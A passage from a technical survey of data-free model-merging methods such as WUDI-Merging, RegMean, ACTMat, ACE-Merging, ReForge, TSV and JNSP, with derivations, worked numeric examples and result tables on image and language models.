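ΔW_m = (Σ_i ΔW_i C_i)(Σ_i C_i)⁻¹.

When ω is very large, this becomes an average of the updates that gives less weight to longer ones. The inverse exists at ω = 0 only if the experts' rows together span the whole input space.

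Cheng and colleagues prefer the iterative version because they found no single ω that suited different tasks. The exact solution was sensitive to ω and usually less accurate than Adam's. They attribute Adam's advantage to implicit regularisation, the tendency of gradient methods to favour some solutions over others without an explicit penalty. Each Adam step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so 300 steps can move it only about 0.003 from the initial sum.

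This preference complicates the theory. If the loss tracked interference closely, solving for its minimum should work at least as well as a short optimisation run towards it. The better results from the short run suggest that the starting point and the optimiser also help the method succeed.

### The converse step

Under the fixed-input proposition, weight changes are approximately combinations of inputs. WUDI-Merging requires the converse, that inputs are combinations of weight changes, which does not follow from the proposition.

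In the matrix form ΔW ≈ BX, where B holds the coefficients and X the inputs, the rows of BX span the same space as the inputs only if BX has the same rank as X. The layer must therefore have at least as many neurons as that space has dimensions, and the coefficients must differ enough between neurons for B to preserve every dimension.

The two-neuron example meets this condition. If the layer had only neuron 1, the single row (0.2, −0.1, 0.1) would be orthogonal to x2 = (0, 1, 1). The reconstruction error ε would then equal x2, and the merged layer's output for x2 could change by any amount without affecting this expert's term in the loss.

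The loss can be zero while interference remains. The updates (2, 0, 0) and (0, −3, 0) from the earlier example are orthogonal, so their sum already has a loss of zero, even though it turns expert A's increase on the input (1, 1, 0) into a decrease. A's update is zero in the second coordinate, so the loss does not measure how the other update changes A's response to that input.

Such gaps are likely in real networks. A down-projection typically has four times as many inputs as neurons, so the rows of its ΔW span at most a quarter of the input space. Small output gradients and cancelling contributions can leave further gaps.

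The converse does hold if ΔW has full rank and the layer has at least as many neurons as input coordinates. But it is then uninformative, because the rows span the entire input space and can reproduce any vector exactly, including inputs from other tasks. Inputs still differ in the size of the coefficients they require. If the rows are (3, 0) and (0, 0.01), the input (1, 0) requires a coefficient of 1/3, but (0, 1) requires 100. The loss is therefore a useful substitute only if a task's inputs lie mainly in directions on which ΔW acts strongly.

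Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Null-Space Filtering for Data-Free Continual Model Merging*, give conditions for a version of this. They write ΔW = BX + E, where E is the error from using fixed inputs, and assume that BX has the same rank as X. Let σ be the smallest non-zero singular value of BX, and let e be the square root of the number of neurons times the largest length allowed for a row of E. If σ > e, the overlap between the input span and the leading right singular vectors of ΔW is at least

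1 − (e/(σ − e))².

The overlap is 1 when the leading vectors span all the inputs and 0 when they are orthogonal to all of the inputs. The guaranteed overlap is 0.75 if σ is three times e, but the formula gives no guarantee if σ is twice e or less.

The theorem assumes the rank condition. Qiu and colleagues motivate this assumption with the neural tangent kernel regime, in which weights move so little that the network is almost linear in them. The condition on σ is also hard to meet, because it concerns the weakest direction in BX, and real inputs usually vary only slightly in many directions.

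### Results on image models

Cheng and colleagues merged experts for eight image-classification tasks in three sizes of CLIP model.

| Average accuracy (Cheng and colleagues) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.0% | 55.0% | 64.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 69.1% | 73.8% | 84.5% |
| Best earlier data-free method | 76.3% | 77.9% | 87.5% |
| Best method using unlabelled test images | 81.1% | 84.9% | 91.0% |
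| WUDI-Merging | 85.2% | 89.1% | 92.6% |
| Joint training on all tasks | 88.9% | not reported | 93.5% |
| Separate experts | 90.8% | 92.9% | 94.2% |

On ViT-B/32, WUDI-Merging came within 3.7 points of joint training. Its gain over task arithmetic was especially large on traffic signs, where accuracy rose from 69.7% to 94.7%, compared with 98.7% for the expert. It trailed the experts most on aerial scenes and textures, by about 10 points each. A comparison in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) implies a similar score for WUDI-Merging on ViT-B/16, about 88.5%.

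Merging took 1 minute 54 seconds and 3 GB of GPU memory for ViT-B/32, and 8 minutes 23 seconds and 4 GB for ViT-L/14.

### Results on language models

Cheng and colleagues merged RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the eight tasks of the GLUE language-understanding benchmark. They report each merged model's score on a task as a percentage of the score of the model fine-tuned on that task. WUDI-Merging averaged 85.3% on RoBERTa-Base and 88.8% on RoBERTa-Large, while the best earlier methods in the comparison averaged 67.8% and 72.8%.

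Merging worked poorly on some tasks, which the averages do not show. On RoBERTa-Base, the merged model scored 78.7% at detecting paraphrases, below the pretrained model's 85.0%. On a test of sentence similarity, it kept only 60.5% of the expert's score.

The largest experiment combined three experts fine-tuned from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, one each for instruction following, mathematics and code. The table again gives scores as percentages of the relevant expert's score. TIES removes small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts, and DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest.

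| Benchmark (Cheng and colleagues) | Task arithmetic | TIES with DARE | WUDI-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 102.7 | 107.9 | 105.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 91.0 | 90.3 | 105.9 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 70.5 | 65.6 | 103.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 50.0 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
| MBPP (code) | 87.7 | 92.4 | 84.7 |
| Average | 80.4 | 87.2 | 91.5 |

WUDI-Merging's higher average comes from its mathematics scores. On code, it had the lowest MBPP score and the second-lowest HumanEval score of the five methods compared, though Cheng and colleagues describe its code results as average. They suspect a conflict between the mathematics and code experts, since other methods also tended to do well on one subject and worse on the other.

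They also suggest that merging recovers less of the experts' performance on language tasks than on image tasks because inputs from different language tasks overlap more. This explanation fits the weighted-sum formula, but they infer the overlap from the merging results rather than measuring it.

### Testing the stand-ins

A good merging score is only indirect evidence that task vectors resemble inputs. An ablation that replaced the rows of ΔW in the loss comes closer to testing whether merging works worse with vectors that don't resemble inputs. Random vectors gave poor results on all three image models. Using more of the task vector consistently improved accuracy, and using all of it worked best.

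The rows of ΔW must therefore contain useful information that random vectors lack, though it may not be about inputs. With many random vectors, the loss penalises deviations equally in all directions, and its minimum is a weighted average of the experts' updates. The rows of ΔW put more weight on directions in which an expert changed strongly. Preserving these large changes might help even if the task's inputs lay in other directions. Replacing the rows with real inputs, or with rows from another task's expert, would help to show whether they work because they resemble inputs or because they preserve large changes.

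Cheng and colleagues' comparison also includes RegMean, a 2023 method by Xisen Jin and colleagues that minimises nearly the same layer-wise interference using statistics of real inputs. It reached 71.8% on ViT-B/32, 13.4 points below WUDI-Merging. This suggests that the stand-ins don't work only by approximating the inputs, but the two methods also weight tasks and solve for the merged weights differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the inputs. The stand-ins may do better because ΔW emphasises inputs with large output gradients, which may matter more to the task than typical inputs do.

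Removing only the task weighting (the division by ‖ΔW_i‖²) lowered the average score from 85.3% to 77.4% on RoBERTa-Base and from 88.8% to 82.4% on RoBERTa-Large.

The choice of optimiser and starting point can matter even more. In *OptMerge*, Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2025) merged five LoRA experts of Qwen2-VL, a model that handles images and text. WUDI-Merging averaged 58.65, below the 60.55 of plain weight averaging. Replacing Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowered the score to 48.88, but starting SGD from the mean of the task vectors instead of their sum raised it to 63.08. All three versions used the same loss and the same stand-ins.

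Wei and colleagues attribute the problem to the low rank of LoRA updates. The loss has no gradient in directions orthogonal to all the experts' rows, so minimising it cannot correct errors there. They also observe that the optimiser could lower the loss by increasing the norm of the merged update, which pushed the model far from its original weights and damaged its language ability.

Measuring interference on real inputs tests the derivation more directly than measuring accuracy does. Cheng and colleagues compared each layer's output in the merged image models with its output in the experts. The differences grew with depth, and under task arithmetic they reached nearly 50% of the length of the expert's final output. WUDI-Merging made the differences substantially smaller and slowed their growth, so minimising the substitute loss did reduce interference on real inputs. The differences still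 grew with depth, partly because the loss treats each layer separately.

Qiu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the converse. Using ViT-B/16 experts for the same eight image tasks, they compared the leading directions of real layer inputs with the leading right singular vectors of ΔW. The overlap was much higher when the inputs and update came from the same task than when they came from different tasks. Among mismatched pairs, it was moderate between two sets of aerial and satellite images and low between house numbers and textures. Two other CLIP models and the language model Flan-T5-Base showed the same pattern.

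This supports the claim that a task's inputs lie disproportionately in directions on which its update acts strongly. But overlap between subspaces does not show whether the update weights those directions correctly relative to one another. The loss depends on these weights because it penalises a deviation along each singular direction in proportion to the square of that direction's singular value. *ACE-Merging* (2026) therefore interprets WUDI-Merging as using ΔWᵀΔW to approximate the input covariance.

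## 2026: estimating input covariance from the weight change

Under plain gradient descent, the rows of ΔW lie in the span of the layer's inputs. In most layers of a real network, that span is the whole space, because fine-tuning feeds the layer far more input vectors than each vector has coordinates. Tasks still differ in how strongly their inputs point along each direction. The input covariance, the average of xxᵀ over a task's inputs to a layer, measures these strengths. (Strictly, it is a second-moment matrix, since it does not subtract the mean.) In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed estimating the covariance from the update Gram matrix ΔWᵀΔW, so that people could merge models by a covariance method without data.

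### How quickly inputs fill the space

Most linear layers of the image model ViT-B/32 receive vectors with 768 coordinates. The model cuts each image into 49 patches and adds one summary token, so each image supplies 50 vectors per layer. Sixteen images supply 800 vectors, which is normally enough to span all 768 dimensions. Down-projections, whose inputs have 3,072 coordinates, need 62 images. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reforge*, collected 6,400 vectors per task and layer from only 128 images. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps with batches of 128 images would supply 12.8 million vectors per layer.

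With batches of 128, the inputs to nearly every layer therefore span the whole space after one training step. The MLP in the last block needs more steps because CLIP models classify an image from the summary token's output alone. Each image therefore contributes only one vector there, as each prompt did in the last MLP of Katz and colleagues' language models, and it takes six batches to supply 768 vectors.

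Inputs can span the whole space and still be much larger in some directions than in others. The inputs (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) span the plane, but their covariance is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01. If merging changes a neuron's first weight by 1, the neuron's output on these inputs changes by 10, while the same change to the second weight changes the output by only 0.1. A merged model can tolerate errors of this size in the second weight but not in the first, which can't be determined from the span alone.

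### RegMean: merging with measured covariances

RegMean, the 2023 method that Cheng and colleagues used as a comparison, builds on this difference. For each layer, it chooses the weights W that minimise the interference summed over tasks:

Σ_t average of ‖(W − W_t)x‖² over the inputs of task t,

where W_t is expert t's weight matrix. If C_t is the input covariance of task t, each average equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (W − W_t)C_t(W − W_t)ᵀ. The inputs therefore affect the result only through C_t. Setting the derivative to zero gives W Σ_t C_t = Σ_t W_t C_t, and so

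W* = (Σ_t W_t C_t)(Σ_t C_t)⁺.

The superscript ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is non-zero and returns zero in the others.

Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 0) in expert A and (0, 1) in expert B. Task A's input covariance has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, task B's has 1 and 9, and the other entries are zero. Averaging the experts gives (0.5, 0.5), but RegMean gives (0.9, 0.9) because it takes each weight mainly from the expert whose inputs are larger in that coordinate. If both covariances were the identity matrix, RegMean would return the plain average.

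RegMean needs example inputs from every task, though no labels. It is also limited because, as Eliasof (2026) points out in *CrossMean*, C_t describes what a layer receives inside expert t, whereas in the merged model the same layer receives the outputs of earlier merged layers. Some later methods merge the layers in order and measure the inputs again as they go. Eliasof's method pairs each input in the merged model with the expert's input for the same token. Such corrections require running data through the networks. An estimate from ΔW can at best recover the covariance inside the expert, so it does not correct this mismatch.

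RegMean also performs better than its reputation suggested. Hameed and colleagues found that the usual code for collecting inputs misses the query, key and value layers in some CLIP implementations, which store the three matrices as one block instead of as separate linear layers. Including these layers raised RegMean's average accuracy on eight image tasks from 79.4% to 83.0% on ViT-B/32 and from 83.1% to 87.6% on ViT-B/16. RegMean is then only 0.9 points behind WUDI-Merging on ViT-B/32, so the 13.4-point gap in Cheng and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence that rows of ΔW work better for merging than real inputs.

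### Expanding the Gram matrix

The method that Hameed and colleagues propose is ACTMat, short for "Approximating Covariances via Task Vectors for Activation Matching". It uses RegMean's formula with ΔW_tᵀΔW_t in place of C_t. Substituting the weighted sum for ΔW, with a constant learning rate η, shows why this might work:

ΔWᵀΔW = η² Σ_n Σ_m (g_n · g_m) x_n x_mᵀ.

The terms with n = m are η²‖g_n‖² x_n x_nᵀ. Their sum is a covariance in which each input is weighted in proportion to the squared length of its output gradient. The other terms, called cross terms, pair different inputs.

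Three approximations lead from this double sum to the covariance of the finished expert. The first drops the cross terms, the second gives all inputs the same average weight, and the third replaces the inputs seen during training with those of the finished expert. Hameed and colleagues call the resulting errors the cross-term error, the correlation error and the drift error. They measure each error as the angle between two matrices, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers, so overall scale doesn't matter. For full-batch gradient descent, they prove that the angle between ΔWᵀΔW and the finished expert's covariance is at most the sum of the three errors. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it gives no reason to expect any of the errors to be small.

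In the earlier example, the inputs x1 = (1, 0, 1) and x2 = (0, 1, 1) had the output gradients (−2, 1) and (1, 0). The squared lengths of these gradients are 5 and 1, and their dot product is −2. With η = 0.1,

ΔWᵀΔW = 0.01·(5·x1x1ᵀ + x2x2ᵀ − 2·x1x2ᵀ − 2·x2x1ᵀ).

The matrix to recover, up to scale, is x1x1ᵀ + x2x2ᵀ.

| Estimate | Cosine with the true matrix | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| ΔWᵀΔW | 0.58 | 54° |
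| ΔWᵀΔW without its cross terms | 0.89 | 27° |
| Identity matrix | 0.73 | 43° |

The cross terms make the estimate worse than the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that inputs point equally in all directions. Without them, the estimate would exaggerate x1 but still be fairly close. The theorem's bound holds here. The cross-term error is 36°, the correlation error is 27°, and a single step has no drift, so the limit is 63°, and the total angle is 54°.

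### When the cross terms cancel

With two samples, there is one pair of cross terms and no others to cancel it. N samples give N terms to keep and N(N − 1) cross terms, so the method depends on the cross terms cancelling each other.

The cross terms between different inputs cancel on average if the output gradients point in random, unrelated directions. Each neuron's weight change is then an independent random mixture of the same inputs, so ΔWᵀΔW is as accurate as a covariance estimated from as many random samples as the layer has neurons. Once the mixtures contain many inputs, more training data does not improve the estimate, but more neurons would. For a layer with 768 input dimensions and 768 neurons, the cosine between the estimate and the true covariance would be about 0.71 if the inputs were spread evenly over all directions, and about 0.97 if they were concentrated in about 50 directions.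 For a down-projection with 3,072 input dimensions and 768 neurons, it would be only about 0.45 with evenly spread inputs.

But a model learns a task only if many samples push the weights in a consistent direction, so output gradients in fine-tuning are not random. In the extreme case in which every sample has the same output gradient g, ΔW equals −ηg(Σ_n x_n)ᵀ. Its Gram matrix then depends on the inputs only through their sum, and doesn't show how they vary around their mean. Over N samples, the contribution of consistent gradients to ΔWᵀΔW grows in proportion to N², and that of random gradients in proportion to N, so the consistent gradients' share increases as training goes on.

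However, cross terms between different uses of the same sample can help. If training uses a sample ten times, the sum has 100 terms that pair those uses, and 90 of them are cross terms. As long as the sample's input x barely changes and its output gradient keeps roughly the same direction, each of those 90 terms is close to a positive multiple of xxᵀ, so it adds to the part of the sum that the method needs.

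### Measurements on ViT-B/16

To measure these errors in practice, Hameed and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on eight image-classification tasks and computed the angles for each task and layer. They assessed the cross-term error by comparing the Gram matrix of the summed gradients with the covariance weighted by squared gradient length. They assessed the correlation error by comparing that weighted covariance with an evenly weighted one, and the drift error by tracking the angle between the covariance at intermediate points of training and the final covariance.

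They report small angles for all three errors and describe the first two as the most significant. They conclude from the small cross-term error that the cross terms are negligible. That doesn't follow, because large cross terms also leave the angle small if their sum is nearly proportional to the covariance, as it would be for cross terms between repeated uses of the same sample. The distinction doesn't matter for merging, but it affects whether the same result would hold for a short run that uses each sample once.

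The theorem also assumes full-batch gradient descent, for which ΔW is exactly proportional to the summed gradients. The image experts were trained with AdamW, batches of 128 and gradient clipping, so ΔWᵀΔW can differ from the Gram matrix of the summed gradients, which adds a fourth error. This error can slightly improve the estimate, as in the two-input example, where Adam's first step gives a cosine of 0.62 with the true matrix and plain gradient descent gives 0.58.

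A direct comparison of ΔWᵀΔW with the input covariance includes every source of error. Hameed and colleagues estimated each layer's covariance from 300 samples and found that its cosine similarity was consistently higher with ΔWᵀΔW than with the identity matrix. But the identity can be an easy baseline to beat. If a layer's inputs all share one large component, their covariance is nearly a single outer product, and in 768 dimensions the identity's cosine similarity with such a matrix is only 0.04. The covariance of a different task would be a harder baseline. Qiu and colleagues partly address this by comparing matched and mismatched tasks.

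### The missing scale

Even if ΔW_tᵀΔW_t is exactly proportional to the covariance, so that C_t = κ_t ΔW_tᵀΔW_t, the factor κ_t is unknown. If κ_t is the same for every task, it cancels in RegMean's formula. Otherwise, tasks with longer updates get too much weight. In the two-expert example, suppose expert B's update is twice as long as it should be relative to A's, which makes its Gram matrix four times too large. The merged weights then change from (0.9, 0.9) to (0.69, 0.97), closer to expert B's (0, 1) in both coordinates.

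On ViT-B/16, Hameed and colleagues computed the ratio of κ between every pair of tasks in each layer and found that the ratios clustered around one. They had trained all the image experts with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. κ may vary much more among experts that different people uploaded to a public collection.

Errors in the estimate do the most damage in directions that few inputs use, because the formula divides by the summed covariance, which is small there. Hameed and colleagues extend a result by Wenju Sun and colleagues to bound the difference between the merged model's loss and an expert's. The bound adds up the interference in each layer and a penalty for errors in the estimated covariances. One factor in the penalty is the squared size of the pseudo-inverse of the summed covariance. If the summed covariance is 0.01 in its weakest direction, this factor is at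 least 10,000.

Low-rank updates need care for the same reason. Eight LoRA adapters of rank 16 give a summed Gram matrix of rank at most 128. In a 768-wide layer, applying the formula to the complete weights would set the merged layer's response to zero in at least 640 directions, losing what the pretrained weights did there. Applying the formula to the weight changes and then adding the pretrained weights avoids this.

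### The squared-loss derivation

*ACE-Merging* derives the same estimate by treating each layer as a linear model with the loss ‖Wx − y‖², where y is the desired output. At the pretrained weights W₀, the residual is e = W₀x − y, and the gradient for one sample is 2exᵀ, whose Gram matrix is 4‖e‖²xxᵀ. If the size of the residual is unrelated to the direction of the input, the average of these Gram matrices is proportional to the input covariance.

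This assumption plays the same role as the absence of correlation error in Hameed's theorem. It fails when a model makes larger errors on some kinds of input than on others, as often happens early in fine-tuning. A task's rare or difficult inputs would then have more weight in the estimate than in the data.

The result so far applies to the gradients of single samples, but ΔW is built from their sum, so estimating the covariance from it introduces cross terms between samples. To remove these terms, the paper also assumes that the average of exᵀ is approximately zero. But then the average gradient at the pretrained weights is also approximately zero, so full-batch gradient descent would leave the model nearly unchanged, and ΔW would consist almost entirely of random differences between samples.

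As support, the paper presents histograms of the entries of ΔW in RoBERTa-Base, GPT-2 and ViT-B/16, which are centred on zero. These histograms cannot test the assumption, because the entries of a nonzero matrix can average zero, as in the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Hameed and colleagues also object that the theorem treats every weight matrix as though it were trained separately on a squared error, and that it assumes the approximation errors vanish instead of measuring them.

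### Corrections to the estimate

*ACE-Merging* adds several corrections to the basic formula. It subtracts the average row from each ΔW before computing the Gram matrix, and adds a small multiple of the identity to each estimate to keep the inverse stable. It also adds the average row of the summed estimates to every row of the matrix it inverts, to include structure that the tasks share.

The method makes two more corrections only when the updates differ greatly in size between tasks. It divides each Gram matrix by its trace, and it adds the strongest 30% of the solution's singular directions back at equal strength. The second correction is there because the largest 5% of singular values can account for more than 99% of the total squared size in such cases. The method decides whether to apply both corrections using γ, the variance of log‖ΔW_t‖² across tasks divided by the square of its mean.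 This is an odd measure of disparity, since multiplying all the updates by the same number changes it.

On GPT-2 models fine-tuned for seven language-understanding tasks, the full method averaged 74.1, compared with 70.2 for the best earlier method tested and 82.0 for the separate experts. The basic formula alone scored 68.7, and RegMean with real inputs scored 68.8. Estimating covariances from the weights therefore worked about as well here as measuring them, and the corrections produced the gain over other methods.

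On RoBERTa-Large, the basic formula reached 80.1% of the experts' performance. Dividing by the trace raised this to 88.0%, and the complete method raised it to 91.7%. On ViT-B/16, γ stayed below the threshold in every layer, and the basic formula achieved 89.9% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for the complete method. This fits Hameed and colleagues' finding that scales hardly differ between tasks on that model.

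The method's formula needs no task data, but its settings vary by model. The multiple of the identity is 0.04 for GPT-2, 0.0002 for RoBERTa-Base and 0.00001 for the others. Someone merging a new family of models would have to choose a value, and the paper leaves a principled way to choose it to future work.

### WUDI-Merging as a covariance method

WUDI-Merging, which Cheng and colleagues derived by using the rows of ΔW as stand-ins for inputs, turns out to minimise the same kind of objective. With D_i = ΔW_m − ΔW_i, its loss for task i is

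‖D_iΔW_iᵀ‖² / ‖ΔW_i‖² = trace(D_i Ĉ_i D_iᵀ), where Ĉ_i = ΔW_iᵀΔW_i / ‖ΔW_i‖².

This is RegMean's objective with Ĉ_i in place of the input covariance. *ACE-Merging* also divides by ‖ΔW_i‖², which is the trace of ΔW_iᵀΔW_i, when the tasks' updates differ in size. It describes WUDI-Merging as approximately using the normalised Gram matrix, but WUDI-Merging's loss uses that matrix exactly. Li and colleagues note this about their own objective, which is the same as that loss.

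Ablations of both methods on RoBERTa-Large show a clear benefit from this division.

The merged models can still differ because ACTMat omits the normalisation and computes the minimum directly, which Cheng and colleagues had decided against. ACTMat's results suggest that the direct solution can work well, at least for experts trained with similar settings. It is also fast. On one GPU, the closed-form method in *ACE-Merging* merged eight ViT-L/14 experts in 4.3 seconds, while 1,000 steps of WUDI-Merging took 127 seconds.

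### ACTMat's results

Hameed and colleagues merged T5 language models fine-tuned on seven multiple-choice tasks and CLIP models fine-tuned on eight image tasks. For the language models, they mainly compared their method with TSV, which is based on the singular vectors of the updates.

| Average accuracy (Hameed and colleagues) | T5-Base | T5-Large | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
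| Pretrained model | 54.0% | 51.3% | 48.2% | 55.5% | 65.2% |
| Weight averaging | 64.8% | 50.9% | 65.5% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| TSV | 72.9% | 74.7% | 83.3% | 88.8% | 91.1% |
| WUDI-Merging | 74.0% | 77.3% | 83.9% | 89.4% | 92.1% |
| ACTMat | 76.0% | 79.8% | 82.9% | 89.5% | 92.2% |
| RegMean, with real inputs | 74.5% | 80.8% | 83.0% | 87.6% | 90.0% |
| Separate experts | 76.0% | 82.4% | 90.4% | 94.6% | 94.1% |

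ACTMat beat TSV by 3.1 points on T5-Base, where it matched the experts' average, and by 5.1 points on T5-Large. In the full results, the next best data-free method was WUDI-Merging, which trailed ACTMat by 2.0 points on T5-Base and 2.5 on T5-Large, although Hameed and colleagues call TSV the next best. On the image models, ACTMat and WUDI-Merging differed by no more than 1 point.

With 20 image tasks, the gap was much larger. On ViT-B/32, ACTMat scored 75.6%, close to TSV's 76.0%, while WUDI-Merging fell to 57.5%. The sum of 20 updates may be too far from a good solution for 300 small steps to reach it. But Li and colleagues report 76.1% for WUDI-Merging with the same model size and number of tasks. The experts or settings in the two studies must differ in some important way, so a ranking from either study alone is weak evidence.

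ACTMat also beat RegMean, which uses measured input covariances, on three of the five models. If ΔWᵀΔW helped only by approximating the input covariance, RegMean should do at least as well. Measured covariances would minimise the interference in each layer more accurately, but low interference per layer does not guarantee high accuracy. As with WUDI-Merging, the extra weight that ΔW gives to inputs with large output gradients may also help.

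### Merging models trained by reinforcement learning

The weighted sum does not depend on where the loss comes from, so the same estimate should apply to reinforcement learning. Hameed and colleagues tested this on three public versions of the open language model OLMo-3-7B, trained with automatically checked rewards for mathematics, code and instruction following. The scores below are for a single attempt at each problem. HumanEval and HumanEval+ test code, AIME is a mathematics competition, and IFEval tests instruction following.

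| Benchmark (Hameed and colleagues) | RegMean | TSV | ACTMat | Relevant expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 55.3 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 62.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 52.0 | 53.3 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.8 | 39.8 | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.8 | 32.0 | 29.8 | 30.7 |
| IFEval | 62.8 | 34.0 | 47.0 | 82.4 |
| Average | 45.7 | 43.6 | 45.9 | 54.1 |

ACTMat has the highest average of the merging methods, but its lead over TSV comes from instruction following. On the other four benchmarks, TSV averages 46.0, ACTMat 45.6 and RegMean 41.5. RegMean keeps far more of the instruction-following expert's ability than either data-free method, but does worse at mathematics. No method comes within 19 points of that expert on IFEval.

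The test was also somewhat easier than ordinary use. The experts were trained on different prompt formats, so the researchers gave each merged model the format of the expert that matched the benchmark. A user would have to know which expert matches a question to choose the right format.

### Combining weights with a few real inputs

Li and colleagues developed ReForge to improve an existing merged model, called the anchor. For each layer, it balances staying close to the anchor's weight change U₀ against reproducing the experts' outputs. In the data-free version, the result is

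ΔW_m = (Σ_t ΔW_t Ĉ_t + λU₀)(Σ_t Ĉ_t + λI)⁻¹,

where Ĉ_t is the normalised Gram matrix and λ sets the pull towards the anchor. "Data-free" applies only to this formula. ReForge chooses λ and other settings by trying up to 200 candidates and measuring their accuracy on labelled validation examples.

To test the estimate itself, Li and colleagues summed the normalised Gram matrices of all tasks in each layer of ViT-B/32 and compared the 32 strongest directions with those of real inputs. The average overlap was between 0.37 and 0.39, where 1 means the same subspace, compared with 0.03 for random directions. The weight changes contain information about the inputs, but the estimate misses more than half of the strongest subspace.

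The researchers also compared the correction ReForge makes to the anchor using ΔW with the one it makes using real inputs. When the anchor was ISO-CTS, a strong data-free merging method, the two corrections' effects on the layers' outputs differed by about 60% of the length of the real-input correction. Replacing the Gram matrices with random or identity matrices raised the difference to 71–73%. This comparison somewhat favours ΔW, because the researchers fitted λ and the correction's scale for ΔW and reused them for the controls.

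Replacing the Gram matrices with random or identity matrices lowered final accuracy by 0.8 to 1.4 points, even when ReForge tuned its settings separately for them. With the identity matrix, ReForge still improved every anchor in this test. The information in the Gram matrices accounted for between a quarter and two thirds of the gain, depending on the anchor and the number of tasks. The tuning and the pull towards the anchor accounted for the rest.

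A further experiment mixed the two sources of information:

(1 − ρ) × Gram matrix of ΔW_t + ρ × covariance from a few real inputs,

after scaling both to a trace of one. A single image supplies only 50 vectors, so its covariance is zero in at least 718 of 768 directions, and the Gram matrix can fill in the others. Starting from ISO-CTS with 20 tasks, ReForge reached 81.5% using weights alone and 80.5% using one unlabelled image per task. The mixture reached 82.8%, the same as using 128 images per task.

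Across nine combinations of anchor and number of tasks, the mixture did at least as well as real inputs alone, with either one or five images per task. This is partly by design, since the search over ρ on validation data can select a value that leaves out the weights. But the mixture matched or beat the 128-image version in four of the nine cases with one image per task, and in seven with five images, so the Gram matrix can replace a good deal of data.

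Even when real inputs were plentiful, they sometimes gave worse results than the weights alone. With eight tasks and ISO-CTS as the anchor, ReForge scored 90.2% using 128 images per task and 89.0% using only the weights. When it started from the pretrained model instead, it scored 84.8% with real inputs and 87.9% with the weights. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, again starting from the pretrained weights, the scores were 0.342 with real inputs and 0.450 with the weights. As in ACTMat's comparison with RegMean, the weight change seems to supply something that the covariance lacks.

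## 2026: which input directions of the update matter

The covariance methods use every right singular vector of ΔW and weight each by its squared singular value. Other merging methods pick a limited number of directions and treat them as the ones that matter for the task. Picking them by singular value requires only the weights, but critics object that a direction's importance also depends on the layer's inputs.

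Because ΔW is a weighted sum of layer inputs, it tends to act strongly on directions that many training inputs share, which is a reason to expect the two criteria to agree to some extent. Small coefficients, cancellation and the optimiser can all weaken this link.

### Task Singular Vectors

Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, introduced the method known as TSV. It merges each layer in four steps:

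1. Compute the singular value decomposition of every expert's ΔW and keep only the largest terms, with an equal share of the rank for each task.
2. Collect the left singular vectors of all tasks in one matrix and the right singular vectors in another.
3. Replace each matrix with the closest one whose vectors are orthogonal and have length one.
4. Multiply the parts back together and add the result to the pretrained weights.

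Suppose two tasks each keep one input direction, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. The closest orthogonal pair is about (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), so each direction turns by 18 degrees.

The case for keeping only strong directions rests on compression. The abstract of *Task Singular Vectors* reports that reducing the updates to 10% of their size preserved 99% of the experts' accuracy. That result applies to experts used separately. For merging, Crisostomi reports that the orthogonalising step lowered a measure of overlap between the tasks' singular vectors and raised accuracy with 8, 14 and 20 tasks. But the step lowers this measure by design and also changes other things, such as the size of the merged update, so the higher accuracy is only indirect evidence that overlap causes the damage.

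### Joint Null-Space Projection

In 2026, Tian Xia proposed a different use for the strongest input directions in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*. The method, JNSP, reserves each task's strongest directions for that task and removes the other tasks' updates from them. For eight experts, it treats each weight matrix as follows:

1. Take the 16 right singular vectors of each ΔW_i with the largest singular values.
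2. For task i, combine the vectors of the other seven tasks and compute an orthonormal basis U_i of their span, which has at most 112 dimensions.
3. Replace ΔW_i with ΔW_i(I − U_iU_iᵀ), which removes the component of every row that lies in that span.
4. Add all the resulting matrices to the pretrained weights, without a scaling factor.

The order of the tasks makes no difference, and merging eight ViT-B/16 models takes about a minute on a CPU. If task j's inputs lay entirely within its own 16 directions, the other updates would no longer affect them. Like WUDI-Merging, JNSP therefore uses an expert's weight changes as a substitute for its inputs.

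A one-neuron example shows the drawback of this protection. Suppose expert A's update is (1, 0), expert B's is (0.6, 0.8), and we keep one direction per task. On the input (1, 0), expert A raises the output by 1, but the sum of the updates raises it by 1.6. JNSP reduces A's update to (0.64, −0.48) and B's to (0, 0.8), so the merged neuron's output rises by 0.64. If B's update had the opposite sign, the plain sum would raise the output by only 0.4, while JNSP would again raise it by 0.64. The projection prevents both double counting and cancellation, but it removes part of what A learned. In either case, WUDI-Merging's loss is zero at a merged update that raises the output by 1.

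| ViT-B/16, eight image tasks (Xia) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 75.23% |
| TIES | 77.57% |
| Iso-CTS | 86.59% |
| TSV | 87.22% |
| WUDI-Merging | 88.47% |
| JNSP | 89.45% |

Xia considers the 12-point lead over TIES secure, but not the 0.98-point lead over WUDI-Merging. Each expert comes from a single training run, and Xia chose to use 16 directions based on accuracy on these same eight tasks. Accuracy was nearly as high with 12 or 20 directions, but fell to 87.08% with 32, presumably because the projection then removes too much of each task's own update.

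### How much the tasks' directions overlap

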